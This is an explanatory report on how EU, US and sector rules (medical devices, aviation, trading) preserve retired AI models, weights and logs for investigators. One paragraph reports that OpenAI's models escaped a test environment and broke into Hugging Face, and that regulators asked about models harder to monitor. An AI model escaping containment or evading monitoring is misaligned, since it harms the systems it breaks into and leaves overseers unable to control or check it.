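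The rule would still give limited protection, because the provider has to inform the authority but doesn't need its permission. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the incident report, so it has a chance to ask for the model, but Article 73 doesn't require the provider to wait for an answer. The rule also applies only after the provider has reported an incident. If nobody has noticed that the loan model discriminates, the bank can retire and delete it without breaching Article 73(6).

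The guidance may also change. It was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a consultation draft, on 26 September, and several of its lists were unfinished. No final version is known, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still describes the guidance as a draft on a page updated after the 2026 amendments.

### When another company supplies the model

If a bank builds its loan system on an OpenAI model, the bank would normally be the provider of the high-risk system, so Article 73(6) would bind the bank. OpenAI could still retire the underlying snapshot on its usual schedule, and the bank might have no copy to preserve.

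Article 25(4) offers a possible solution. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The bank could use this agreement to make OpenAI keep the snapshot for several years and restore it if an authority asks. The Digital Omnibus added fines for breaching Article 25(4), which may strengthen the bank's position in negotiations. But the article doesn't explicitly require the agreement to cover retired models. Like the other high-risk duties, it also won't apply to loan systems until December 2027.

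### What authorities can demand to see

Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the documentation of a high-risk system and to the data used to train and test it. They can see the source code only if they need it to check compliance and tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. Article 74 doesn't mention weights, but Annex VII does refer to them. It allows an outside assessor to examine a trained model and its "relevant parameters" before the system goes on sale, if other checks have proved insufficient. A company might argue from this difference that Article 74 doesn't cover weights. An authority could respond that it also has general powers under EU product safety law, including access to the software embedded in a product.

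The AI Office, part of the European Commission, holds this power for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to assess compliance when the company's documents are not enough, or to investigate large-scale risks. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that fails to provide access can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

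The Digital Omnibus added a power that could help preserve models. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Under the new Article 75a, it can order the provider to give access to such a system and to retain "all data and documents" that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. Weights are data in the ordinary sense, so the Office could reasonably name them in an order. But the text does not mention them, and a provider might object that "data" means records about the system, not the system itself. An order that names the snapshot, the weights and the serving stack would leave less room for that objection.

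The AI Office cannot use these powers to recover a model that the company has already deleted. It could still examine the documents and perhaps the training data, but training a new model on the same data would be very expensive and would not reproduce the old one exactly. It is uncertain whether the Office could fine a company for failing to give access to a model deleted before anyone requested access, because the company could argue that no rule had required it to keep the model. Deleting the model after receiving a request would be much harder to defend.

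The AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine under its new powers over AI systems, so a model could remain relevant for years after its retirement. But the company has no automatic duty to keep the model for those five years. The Office has to order its preservation before the company deletes it.

Even when the model still exists, an authority has to work out how to examine it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that providers have no standard way to disclose evidence to outside investigators. If the provider offers only an API, the authority would also need version attestation to know which weights produced the responses.

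*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping from a test environment, and that OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the AI Office. The Commission has since requested more information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, which has had incidents of its own. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. A company can answer most of these questions from its records, and the Commission is not known to have ordered either company to preserve the models involved.

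### The EU Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties of their own since 2 August 2025. Many follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories agree to keep:

- documentation of each model for at least ten years after its release
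- detailed records of safety and risk management for at least ten years, if the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk"
- reports of serious incidents involving such a model for at least five years.

The model documentation could help somebody restore an old system. It gives the model's version and release date, its architecture, how it was trained and the software and hardware it depends on. The AI Office can ask for it, and companies that build products on the model can obtain the parts they need, normally within 14 days. However, neither the Act nor the Code requires developers to keep the weights.

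It does require developers of the most powerful models to protect the weights from theft. That duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so an archived model should remain protected after retirement. But a developer could avoid the work of securing an archive by deleting the model.

The Code also gives independent evaluators free access to a model so that they can look for risks after its release. This access is broader than ordinary customers' and includes versions with few safety restrictions. But signatories offer it for their most advanced versions, and nothing in the overview suggests that it continues after a model is retired. Evaluators who wanted to compare a new model with its predecessor would need to have tested the predecessor while they still had access to it.

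Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act. OpenAI may never have to complete the documentation for GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the California lawsuits, if it has withdrawn the model everywhere by then.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

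The only retention period in SB 53 concerns redactions. A company can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but it must keep what it removed for five years. The law also requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company protects unpublished weights, and it counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical incident if the access leads to death or injury. These provisions cover theft and tampering, so a developer that deletes a retired model does not breach them.

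New York's legislature originally went further. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that it passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep these records while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. But the bill did not require developers to keep the model itself, which anyone repeating the tests would need.

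Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of its wording follows SB 53, and it shares that law's focus on published frameworks and reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The amended text is not known to include any duty to preserve weights.

California's rules on automated decisions in employment require companies to keep more of the evidence a claimant would need. The state's Civil Rights Council brought them into force on 1 October 2025. Employers must keep job applications, selection criteria and "automated-decision system data" for four years. The last category covers the system's inputs and outputs, and data used to develop or customise it for that employer. Once an employer knows of a formal complaint, it must keep the relevant records until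 the case is over.

Suppose an employer used a language model to rank job applicants. An expert could look for bias in four years of rankings and in any past hiring decisions used to fine-tune the model. But the rules cover the data that went into the model and its results, not the model itself, so the expert could run a counterfactual test only if the employer or its supplier had kept a copy of the model.

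### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The US has no federal law on what AI developers must keep. On 29 September 2026, leading companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

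Public accounts of the Accord do not mention retired models. An auditor could still ask to see one, particularly when checking a company's explanation of a past incident, but the company could say it no longer has the model. The January standards would be a convenient place to deal with this, for example by requiring companies to record the fingerprint of every released snapshot and tell the auditor before deleting one.

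Congress is considering three more ambitious proposals, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in ways that could affect preservation:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so any rule on keeping models would probably have to come from elsewhere.
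- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If the regulator recorded the fingerprint of the version it approved, investigators could later check whether a restored model was the same one.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Both sides in such a case might want to test the model to find out why it acted as it did.

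These uses are possible, but none of the three proposals is known to require developers to keep a retired model. The proposals focus on whether a new model is safe to release. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### Technical guidance that goes further

Some technical guidance covers record-keeping that the laws leave out. In 2023, the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published an assessment catalogue for companies that want to show their AI systems are trustworthy. The institute asks them to store the weights and track versions, so that an assessor can link a system's behaviour to a particular model. Software engineers have long done the same with code, so this should not be difficult.

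The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses retirement more directly in the playbook that accompanies its AI Risk Management Framework. It warns that deleting models indiscriminately can create risks, because a system may later be relevant to a legal or security investigation. It therefore suggests that organisations account for such investigations in their policies on decommissioning AI.

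Both documents are voluntary, and neither gives an outsider the right to examine a stored model. But they would make it harder for a developer to argue that nobody could have expected it to keep one. Lawmakers could also draw on them to add weights to the list of documents in Article 18, a short change that would apply the same ten-year period to weights.

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

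| Law or proposal | What the company must keep | Period | Who may see it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical and compliance documents | 10 years from market launch | National authorities, and equality bodies through them | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Automatic logs under the provider's control | At least 6 months | National authorities | Applies from the same dates |
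| EU AI Act, Article 73(6) | The system, unaltered by the provider's investigation | From the incident report until the provider informs the authorities | National authorities or the AI Office | Applies since August 2026, but probably has little effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 74 and 92 | Nothing extra, since these are powers of access | None | National authorities (74) and the AI Office (92) | Article 92 enforceable since August 2026; Article 74 depends on the high-risk rules |
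| EU AI Act, Article 75a | Data and documents named in an order | Set by the order | AI Office | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Model documentation, safety records and incident reports | 10 years, or 5 for incident reports | AI Office, with some documentation for business customers | Voluntary, in use |
| California SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | The public sees the redacted versions | In force |
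| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and reports, on California's model | No period known for weights | State officials, with public versions | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California employment rules | Personnel records and automated-decision data | 4 years, or until a complaint is resolved | State investigators, and claimants through the courts | In force |
| White House Accord | No known duty to keep models | None known | Outside auditors | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
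| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | No known duty to keep models | None known | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Not law |

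## What do medical-device and aviation rules preserve for investigators?

Makers of medical devices and operators of aircraft have had to keep evidence for investigators for decades. The main software standard for medical devices goes further than the AI laws because it requires manufacturers to archive the software itself as well as documents about it. In aviation, flight recorders ("black boxes") store a record of what happened on board, so the equivalent for an AI model would be its logs rather than its weights.

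### Records tied to the device's lifetime

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to look for bleeding on brain scans. In May, version 3 misses a bleed and the patient suffers lasting damage. The manufacturer replaces it with version 4 in July, and the family sues a year later. The table shows what the manufacturer should still have.

| Rule or standard | What the manufacturer keeps | For how long |
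|---|---|---|
| US quality rules, built on the standard ISO 13485 | Design, production and complaint records | The device's lifetime, as the manufacturer defines it, and at least 2 years from release |
| US adverse-event rules | A file on each event, including how the company decided whether to report it | 2 years from the event or the device's expected life, whichever is longer |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Technical documentation, declaration of conformity and certificates | 10 years after the last device goes on the market, or 15 for implants |
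| Software standard IEC 62304 | The released software, its components and its documentation | The software's lifetime, as the manufacturer defines it, or longer if the law requires |

Medical-device rules cover software intended for medical purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. A general chatbot isn't normally a medical device, even if people ask it about their symptoms.

The current US quality rules for medical devices took effect on 2 February 2026. They set no general retention period, so the one in ISO 13485 applies. This changed little in practice, because the previous rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), also required manufacturers to keep records for the device's expected life and for at least two years.

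The consultancy Johner Institute points out that ISO 13485 lets manufacturers determine the period. This suits a pacemaker better than software that the manufacturer replaces every year. If the manufacturer gave one version of the software a lifetime of one year, it could discard many of that version's records two years after release. A family might not learn until after that that the software had missed an early tumour. Companies do look for records they can discard. In *Control of Records Retention Time as per ISO13485*, on a forum for quality managers, vijaygaddan asked which files needed keeping for only two years, because the poster's company was moving and thinking of shredding what it didn't need.

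Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, can see the records. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), a manufacturer that stores them away from the inspected site must produce them within one or two working days. The new rules also ended an exemption that let manufacturers withhold internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews from inspectors. Those records could show whether managers knew that version 3 was missing bleeds. The FDA doesn't expect companies to record every change they considered early in the design, so details of abandoned training runs may not survive.

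*Control of records*, in the eCFR, the official online edition of US federal regulations, requires complaint records to include the device's identifier, what went wrong and any correction the company made. For software that is a device in its own right, the identifier normally includes the version number. An investigator can therefore trace a complaint to the version the hospital was using. Complaints about chatbots often can't be linked to a version in this way.

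Companies must keep a separate file for deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. eCFR's *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files or records* requires this file to include the company's deliberations over whether it had to report the event. FDA staff can copy the file, and the company must keep it for the full retention period even if it stops distributing the device. Hospitals must keep their own files for two years.

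### Longer periods and broader access in Europe

The EU Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to keep documentation for ten years after the last device covered by the same declaration of conformity goes on the market. One of the Regulation's annexes, reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, has similar wording. If the manufacturer sold the brain-scan software under the same declaration from 2026 to 2031, it would have to keep the documentation until 2041. The manufacturer can't shorten this period by defining a shorter lifetime for the device.

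Importers and the manufacturer's EU representative must keep some of the documents for the same period, so an investigator might be able to get a declaration or certificate even if the manufacturer has gone out of business.

Besides documents, authorities can require free samples of a device or, if that is impracticable, access to it under Article 10 of the Regulation (July 2026 version on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website). For software running on the manufacturer's servers, access could mean letting an examiner submit scans and see the results. But Article 10 doesn't say how long after the last sale the manufacturer must be able to provide samples or access, so it may not help with a version that no longer runs.

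Medical-device rules also give injured patients more help than the AI Act gives rejected loan applicants. If an authority has reason to believe that a device caused damage, it must, on request, help the patient get the manufacturer's information and documentation. Data protection and intellectual property rules still apply, and the authority can leave disclosure to the courts if they ordinarily handle it.

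Some of these details may change, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules and amend the list of product laws that determines how the AI Act applies to devices.

### Archiving the software itself

Documents can show how the manufacturer tested version 3 of the software, but investigators need the software itself to check whether it would have found the bleed on a brighter copy of the scan. IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical software, is the closest precedent for a rule on preserving AI models.

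According to OpenRegulatory, which publishes guidance for makers of medical software, the standard requires a manufacturer to finish testing a version, assess any remaining faults, record how it was built and archive it before release. The archive must contain the software and its configuration items, meaning the parts whose versions the company tracks.

The standard was written for conventional programs and doesn't mention weights. But a device's AI model can't work without them, so they should count as part of the released software that the manufacturer archives. The same applies to the code that prepares each scan for the model.

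The record of how the software was built is less useful for AI than for ordinary software. Engineers can often rebuild an ordinary program from its source code if they have the right tools and settings, but retraining a model doesn't reproduce the same weights.

An expert with version 3 from the archive and the original scan from the hospital could repeat the analysis, then rerun it on altered copies of the scan. The expert could also run versions 2 and 4 to see whether an update had introduced the fault or fixed it. These tests should be easier than they would be for a chatbot because this model, like Rotterdam's, has a narrow task.

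IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to archive software versions but doesn't specify how quickly they must be able to run one, or on what hardware. It also gives outsiders no right of access, so the family would need a court order or help from a regulator. It is a technical standard, not a law, although the FDA recognises it and manufacturers widely use it to show that they developed their software properly.

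### Devices whose AI is updated

Each update is a new release, so a manufacturer that follows the standard should archive every version it puts into use. Archiving matters more as updates become easier. In the US, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes to an AI model and how they will be tested. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time. A hospital might go through several versions in a year, and a lawsuit might concern one that was in use for only six weeks.

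Software that keeps learning after installation would be harder to preserve. Each hospital's copy would diverge from the archived release, so the manufacturer would have to save copies from each hospital at intervals. Without those copies, an investigator might have to recover the model from the hospital's computer, as Oygenblik and colleagues did in experiments.

A more immediate problem is that a manufacturer that builds a device on someone else's model may have no copy of the weights to archive, like the bank that built its loan system on an OpenAI model. IEC 62304 does require the manufacturer to identify the outside component and its version.

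According to the FDA, US quality rules require device manufacturers to assess suppliers based on the risk of what they supply and its effect on the finished device. A manufacturer could cite this duty when asking an AI supplier to preserve each model snapshot for the device's lifetime, though a large AI company might refuse a small customer.

### Changing a device after an incident

The EU Regulation also protects evidence after a serious incident. Under Article 89, the manufacturer must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the device, or a sample from the same batch, in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Article 73(6) of the AI Act follows this clause closely.

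The clause was designed for physical objects. If an infusion pump gives a patient too much of a drug, an engineer who takes it apart may destroy the only evidence of a stuck valve. With software, the manufacturer can examine a copy and leave the original alone, so the greater danger is an update. Installing version 4 on the hospital's computer could erase version 3's settings and local logs, even if the manufacturer has archived the version 3 program.

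Except in an emergency, Article 87 of the Regulation requires manufacturers to report a "field safety corrective action", such as a software update to prevent further serious incidents, before they carry it out. This gives the authority a chance to ask for a copy of the affected system first. A routine update that also replaces the faulty version might not count as a corrective action, so the manufacturer could install it without telling the authority beforehand.

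### What flight recorders capture

Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed, heading and the positions of the controls, and must hold at least the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder picks up the pilots' conversation, radio calls and background sounds. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), investigators can use those sounds to work out engine speed, system failures and the timing of events. The FAA makes the US aviation rules, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents.

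A cockpit voice recorder runs in a loop, recording over its oldest audio. In a serious crash the aircraft usually loses power, which stops the recorder and preserves the last part of the flight. After a safe landing the recorder keeps running, and can record over an earlier incident, until somebody switches off the aircraft's power or pulls the recorder's circuit breaker. The relevant audio is therefore more likely to survive after a crash than after a near miss. An incident involving a chatbot is more like a near miss, because the service keeps running and routine deletion continues.

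In the US, Part 830 of the NTSB's regulations requires an aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage, cargo, recordings and maintenance records, as far as possible, after an accident or reportable incident. This duty lasts until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. Nobody may move the wreckage before then except to rescue people, protect it from further damage or protect the public. Anyone who must move it should first, if possible, sketch, photograph and make notes on its original position. The operator must also keep its internal documents about the event until the NTSB says otherwise.

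The duty to preserve evidence begins with the event, so an injured passenger does not have to hire a lawyer and send a letter first. This is a major advantage over a litigation hold, but preservation still depends on someone acting in time.

### How the recording of Flight 1282 was lost

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel filling an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries, and the pilots returned safely to Portland.

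The cockpit voice recorder on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 held two hours of audio. The airline's manual told crews to pull the recorder's circuit breaker, if possible, as soon as they had secured the aircraft, but by the time maintenance staff pulled it, the recorder had recorded over the whole flight. The surviving audio starts about 1 hour 20 minutes after the door plug blew out, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). By then the aircraft had been on the ground for more than an hour.

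The captain and a flight attendant had repeatedly tried and failed to speak over the aircraft's internal phone. Because of the loss, the NTSB couldn't tell whether the noise of rushing air was the only reason. Depending on the cause, the remedy might have been different equipment, procedures or training.

The investigators could still establish why the plug had blown out because they had the aircraft and later recovered the plug. Marks on the plug showed that it had slid upwards before coming away. Its bolt holes lacked the damage that bolts would have caused, so the four bolts meant to hold it down must have been missing.

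Investigators then tested the undamaged plug on the other side of the same aircraft. With its four bolts removed, it stayed in place until two people pulled it upwards with an estimated force of more than 150 pounds. This helped explain how a plug without bolts could have lasted through the aircraft's 154 flights. Boeing engineers then used data from the last nine flights to estimate the forces that might have moved the plug that came off. They estimated that the aircraft's motion had briefly reduced the plug's effective weight from 63 pounds to about 25. The NTSB concluded that the plug had crept upwards by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until it came free.

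Boeing also worked out what would have happened if only some of the bolts had been missing. Either of the two bolts at the lower hinges would have stopped the plug from rising. The two upper bolts together would have let the plug move slightly but kept it in its frame. No voice or data recording could have provided these counterfactual findings. They came from knowledge of the design and would have been much harder to reach if every plug and drawing had disappeared.

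Neither the aircraft nor the drawings could show who had left the bolts out. Boeing staff had opened the plug in the factory to allow repairs to nearby rivets, but nobody had created the removal record the company required. None of the workers on duty said they knew who had opened it. Similarly, a preserved AI model can't show who approved an update.

Problems with Boeing's procedure for removing parts went back at least ten years, but the NTSB found that the FAA's audit and record systems couldn't identify repeated failures. The NTSB's recommendations included keeping compliance and audit records for longer than five years, according to CBS News.

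### From 2-hour to 25-hour recorders

Overwritten voice recordings hindered 22 NTSB investigations between June 2019 and February 2025, including the one into Flight 1282. Ten of the 22 concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Crews often continue their journey after an incursion, and the NTSB learned of three of the ten late.

The agency first tried to solve the problem through better procedures, asking the FAA in 2002 to require operators to switch off the recorder immediately after a reportable event. The FAA instead advised operators to add this step to their checklists. More than two decades later, Alaska's procedure still depended mainly on two pilots remembering it after an emergency. The airline has since added reminders to the checklists for dispatchers, duty officers and maintenance staff.

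Longer recordings are less likely to be overwritten when someone forgets to pull the recorder's circuit breaker. Cockpit voice recorders held 30 minutes of audio when they came into use in 1966, and later two hours. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet lined up to land on a taxiway at San Francisco and flew over aircraft waiting there. By the time the airline understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the audio. The NTSB responded in 2018 by recommending 25-hour recorders. Europe already planned to require them on large aircraft built from 2021.

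The FAA proposed a similar rule in December 2023, a month before Flight 1282. Congress passed its own requirement in May 2024, and the FAA issued its final rule on 2 February 2026. FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice to operators dated 10 August 2026, gives the deadlines:

- New airliners need a 25-hour recorder if they were built on or after 16 May 2025.
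- Other heavy aircraft, with no more than 29 passenger seats, need one if they are built on or after 2 February 2027.
- Lighter aircraft that must carry a voice recorder need the longer version if they are built on or after 2 February 2029.
- Existing airliners need one by 16 May 2030.

Many older US airliners can therefore still fly with two-hour recorders. The aircraft used for Flight 1282 falls under the 2030 deadline.

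Cost is one reason for the staggered dates. In a new aircraft, a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. Upgrading an existing aircraft means buying a new unit for around $25,000. The FAA estimated the equipment cost for the existing fleet at $582 million, although the NTSB thought far fewer aircraft would need new recorders.

A 25-hour recorder would have kept the whole of Flight 1282, but it won't help if an aircraft keeps flying for several days before anyone reports an incident. Chatbot logs usually last longer than a day, but people may take months to connect a death or a refused loan with an AI model.

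### Limits on the use of recordings

Pilots work under constant recording partly because the law limits what others can do with the audio. US law generally forbids the NTSB to release the voice recording, and the agency publishes only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. The FAA can't use the recording to fine pilots or take away their licences.

Someone suing over a plane crash can't normally demand the cockpit recording or the unpublished parts of its transcript. A judge must first review the material privately and decide that the person needs it for a fair trial. If the judge allows access, a protective order must stop the parties from circulating the recording or using it in other cases. The law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, because the agency investigates to prevent future accidents rather than to decide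 who should pay.

These protections haven't removed pilots' worries. When the FAA proposed 25-hour recorders, 37 commenters raised privacy concerns. Several unions feared that recordings would leak. Others warned that longer recordings would expose pilots to discipline over earlier, unrelated flights, or that crews would speak less freely and make more mistakes. The FAA replied that it had no reports of its staff misusing recordings, but that it had no authority over what an airline does with a recording once it's returned. That is a large gap for pilots worried about their employers.

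Only part of this arrangement would suit AI. Users who confide in a chatbot have a strong interest in privacy, and rules like those for cockpit audio could let investigators use the logs without publishing them. Private examination by a judge and strict protective orders could also protect trade secrets in a preserved model. The ban on penalties is harder to transfer because it encourages individual pilots to speak openly, while the party that needs protection in an AI case is usually the company. If a developer could keep its old models on condition that nobody used them against it in court, safety researchers might learn more, but injured users would lose much of the benefit.

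### Why a flight recorder is not like a model's weights

People sometimes call for AI systems to have a black box like an aircraft's. It would keep a valuable record of what a system did, but nobody could use that record to run the system again. The evidence from Flight 1282 illustrates this difference.

| Evidence in aviation | Closest equivalent for an AI model | What happened with Flight 1282 |
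|---|---|---|
| Cockpit voice recording | Saved conversations | The recorder overwrote it |
| Flight data recording | Logs of settings, tool calls and system activity | About 68 hours survived |
| Factory records | Records of training, testing and updates | Nobody created the crucial removal record |
| Another part of the same design | The preserved snapshot and its serving stack | Investigators tested the plug on the other side |
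| Drawings and engineering data | Code, architecture and training documentation | Boeing calculated the effect of each missing bolt |

Aviation rules focus on recordings partly because recordings are lost fastest. After an accident, other aircraft of the same type are usually still in service and can be examined. After the blowout, Alaska Airlines grounded its 737-9s and inspected the same plugs on each one. Manufacturers also have to keep the design data because they need it to keep the remaining aircraft safe. Investigators can therefore count on finding the design, even though accident rules don't require anyone to preserve a spare aircraft.

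A hosted model has no such fleet, because customers don't hold copies of it. Millions of people may use the same snapshot, but they all reach it through services controlled by one company and perhaps a few cloud partners. When those services close and the developer deletes its copies, none are left. Trading algorithms have a similar weakness because they usually run only on the trading firm's own systems.

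An AI investigation is also more likely than a crash investigation to begin after the product has been retired. Airliners often fly for decades, and a crash is normally obvious at once, so investigators begin while the type is still in service. The median model in Siddiqui's census lasted about 16 months, and discrimination can take longer than that to come to light.

A model snapshot's weights can be copied exactly and don't wear out, so one verified copy, used with the logs, can stand in for the model that every user of that snapshot encountered. Another aircraft of the same design is a less reliable substitute because its parts have their own history. The two door plugs on Flight 1282 had the same design, but only one was missing its bolts.

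## What do financial trading rules preserve, and who may inspect it?

Trading firms, like AI developers, run their software on their own systems, change it often and seldom let outsiders see it. Suppose a firm's trading algorithm floods a market with mistaken orders and the firm replaces it a month later. A regulator who investigates the following year should be able to get a record of every order the algorithm sent, but possibly not the algorithm itself.

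| Rule or guidance | Orders and messages | The algorithm and its settings |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 (US brokers) | 3 years for orders and business messages, 6 years for the daily record of trades | Not listed, apart from records of some risk controls |
| MiFID II, MiFIR and RTS 6 (EU trading firms) | 5 years | Records of tests and changes, but not the algorithm itself |
| Regulation SCI (US exchanges and similar bodies) | Left to other rules | 5 years for records of system changes, but not the old systems |
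| FINRA's 2015 guidance (US brokers) | Nothing extra | Old versions of the code, for a "reasonable" period |

### Records that nobody can quietly change

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the country's securities markets. Its Rule 17a-4, set out in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, specifies which records brokers must keep and how to store them. Most of these records must be easily accessible for the first two years.

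A broker that stores its records electronically must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep a full audit trail. The audit trail must show who changed or deleted a record and when, and include enough information to re-create the original. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* explains that the first option was the only one until the rule was amended in 2022. If chatbot companies had to store conversations in either of these ways, they could not lose one without leaving evidence of what happened to it.

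The SEC, the industry's self-regulatory bodies and state regulators can demand any of these records immediately. If another company stores them, that company must give the SEC a written undertaking to cooperate. The broker must also name a senior manager or an independent third party who will supply the records if the broker fails to. A broker that leaves the business must still keep its records for the rest of the required period. Customers have no right of access under the rule, though a court can order a broker to disclose records in a lawsuit.

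Rule 17a-4 doesn't list trading algorithms among the records brokers must keep. Only one passage deals with replaced software, and it covers the reports brokers run to spot unusual activity in customers' accounts. A broker must keep each report for 18 months or be able to produce it again on request. If the broker has changed its system and can't reproduce the report in the same format, it can run the old data through the new system and explain each change that affected the result. If it can't reproduce the report at all, it must hand over the settings it used at the time.

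This works for a simple report because an examiner can tell from a list of thresholds which accounts the old system would have flagged. But nobody can predict a language model's answers from its temperature and system prompt, so the same approach would not work there.

### Europe's rules for trading algorithms

In the EU, a regulation called MiFIR requires all investment firms to keep data on their orders and transactions for five years. A related directive, MiFID II, adds duties for high-frequency traders, which use algorithms to send and cancel orders very rapidly. According to *Record-keeping obligations of HFT firms* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, these traders must store accurate, time-sequenced records of every order, including cancellations. The final chapter of the technical standard RTS 6, *High-Frequency Algorithmic Trading Technique and Final Provisions*,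 also sets a five-year period for these records.

These records include a code for the person or algorithm responsible for each order, so an investigator can trace a bad order to a particular algorithm. But the firm itself assigns the code, which makes it weaker evidence than version attestation.

RTS 6, published as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), also covers how firms develop their algorithms. The FCA's *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), a UK copy of the relevant chapter, requires a firm to have clear methods for testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The firm must record when it made each material change to the software, what the change was, and who made and approved it. National regulators can ask for a description of the firm's strategies, limits and risk controls.

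In the example, the regulator could learn that the firm changed the algorithm in February, who approved the change and which tests it passed. But RTS 6 doesn't expressly require the firm to keep the old algorithm, so the regulator might not be able to check whether the February change caused the mistaken orders.

### Exchanges, and FINRA's advice on old code

Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, covers the technology of exchanges, clearing agencies and some other trading venues. These bodies must keep compliance documents, including records of system changes, for five years. The SEC can inspect the documents, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to keep a replaced system in working order.

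Regulation SCI doesn't cover brokers' trading algorithms. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that supervises US brokers, comes closer to asking for the software itself. Its *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015) suggests that firms archive versions of their code "in a retrievable manner" for a period that is reasonable given the firm's size and the complexity of its trading. FINRA also suggests keeping a plain summary of each algorithm, so that regulators can understand what it was meant to do without reading the code first.

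FINRA's notice is a useful model for AI because it covers every version, not just the latest. But it is advice rather than a binding rule, and a firm could retrieve old code from an archive without being able to run it. FINRA based its suggestions largely on problems it had found in examinations and investigations, including firms with poor controls over how they changed and tested algorithms.

### What banks should keep when they retire a model

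Banks use statistical models to set prices, estimate losses and decide who gets a loan. US guidance used to mention retired models. Under the 2011 version, available in a copy from the FDIC (2024), a US bank regulator, banks were supposed to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or "recently retired". The inventory was supposed to include information about each model, such as its purpose, inputs and last update, but it did not have to include the model itself.

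The regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an inventory of models "under development or in use" and no longer mentions retired ones. It also excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that a bank used to assess loan applications. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, they plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI models, including generative ones. Respondents could use that request to raise the issue of retired models.

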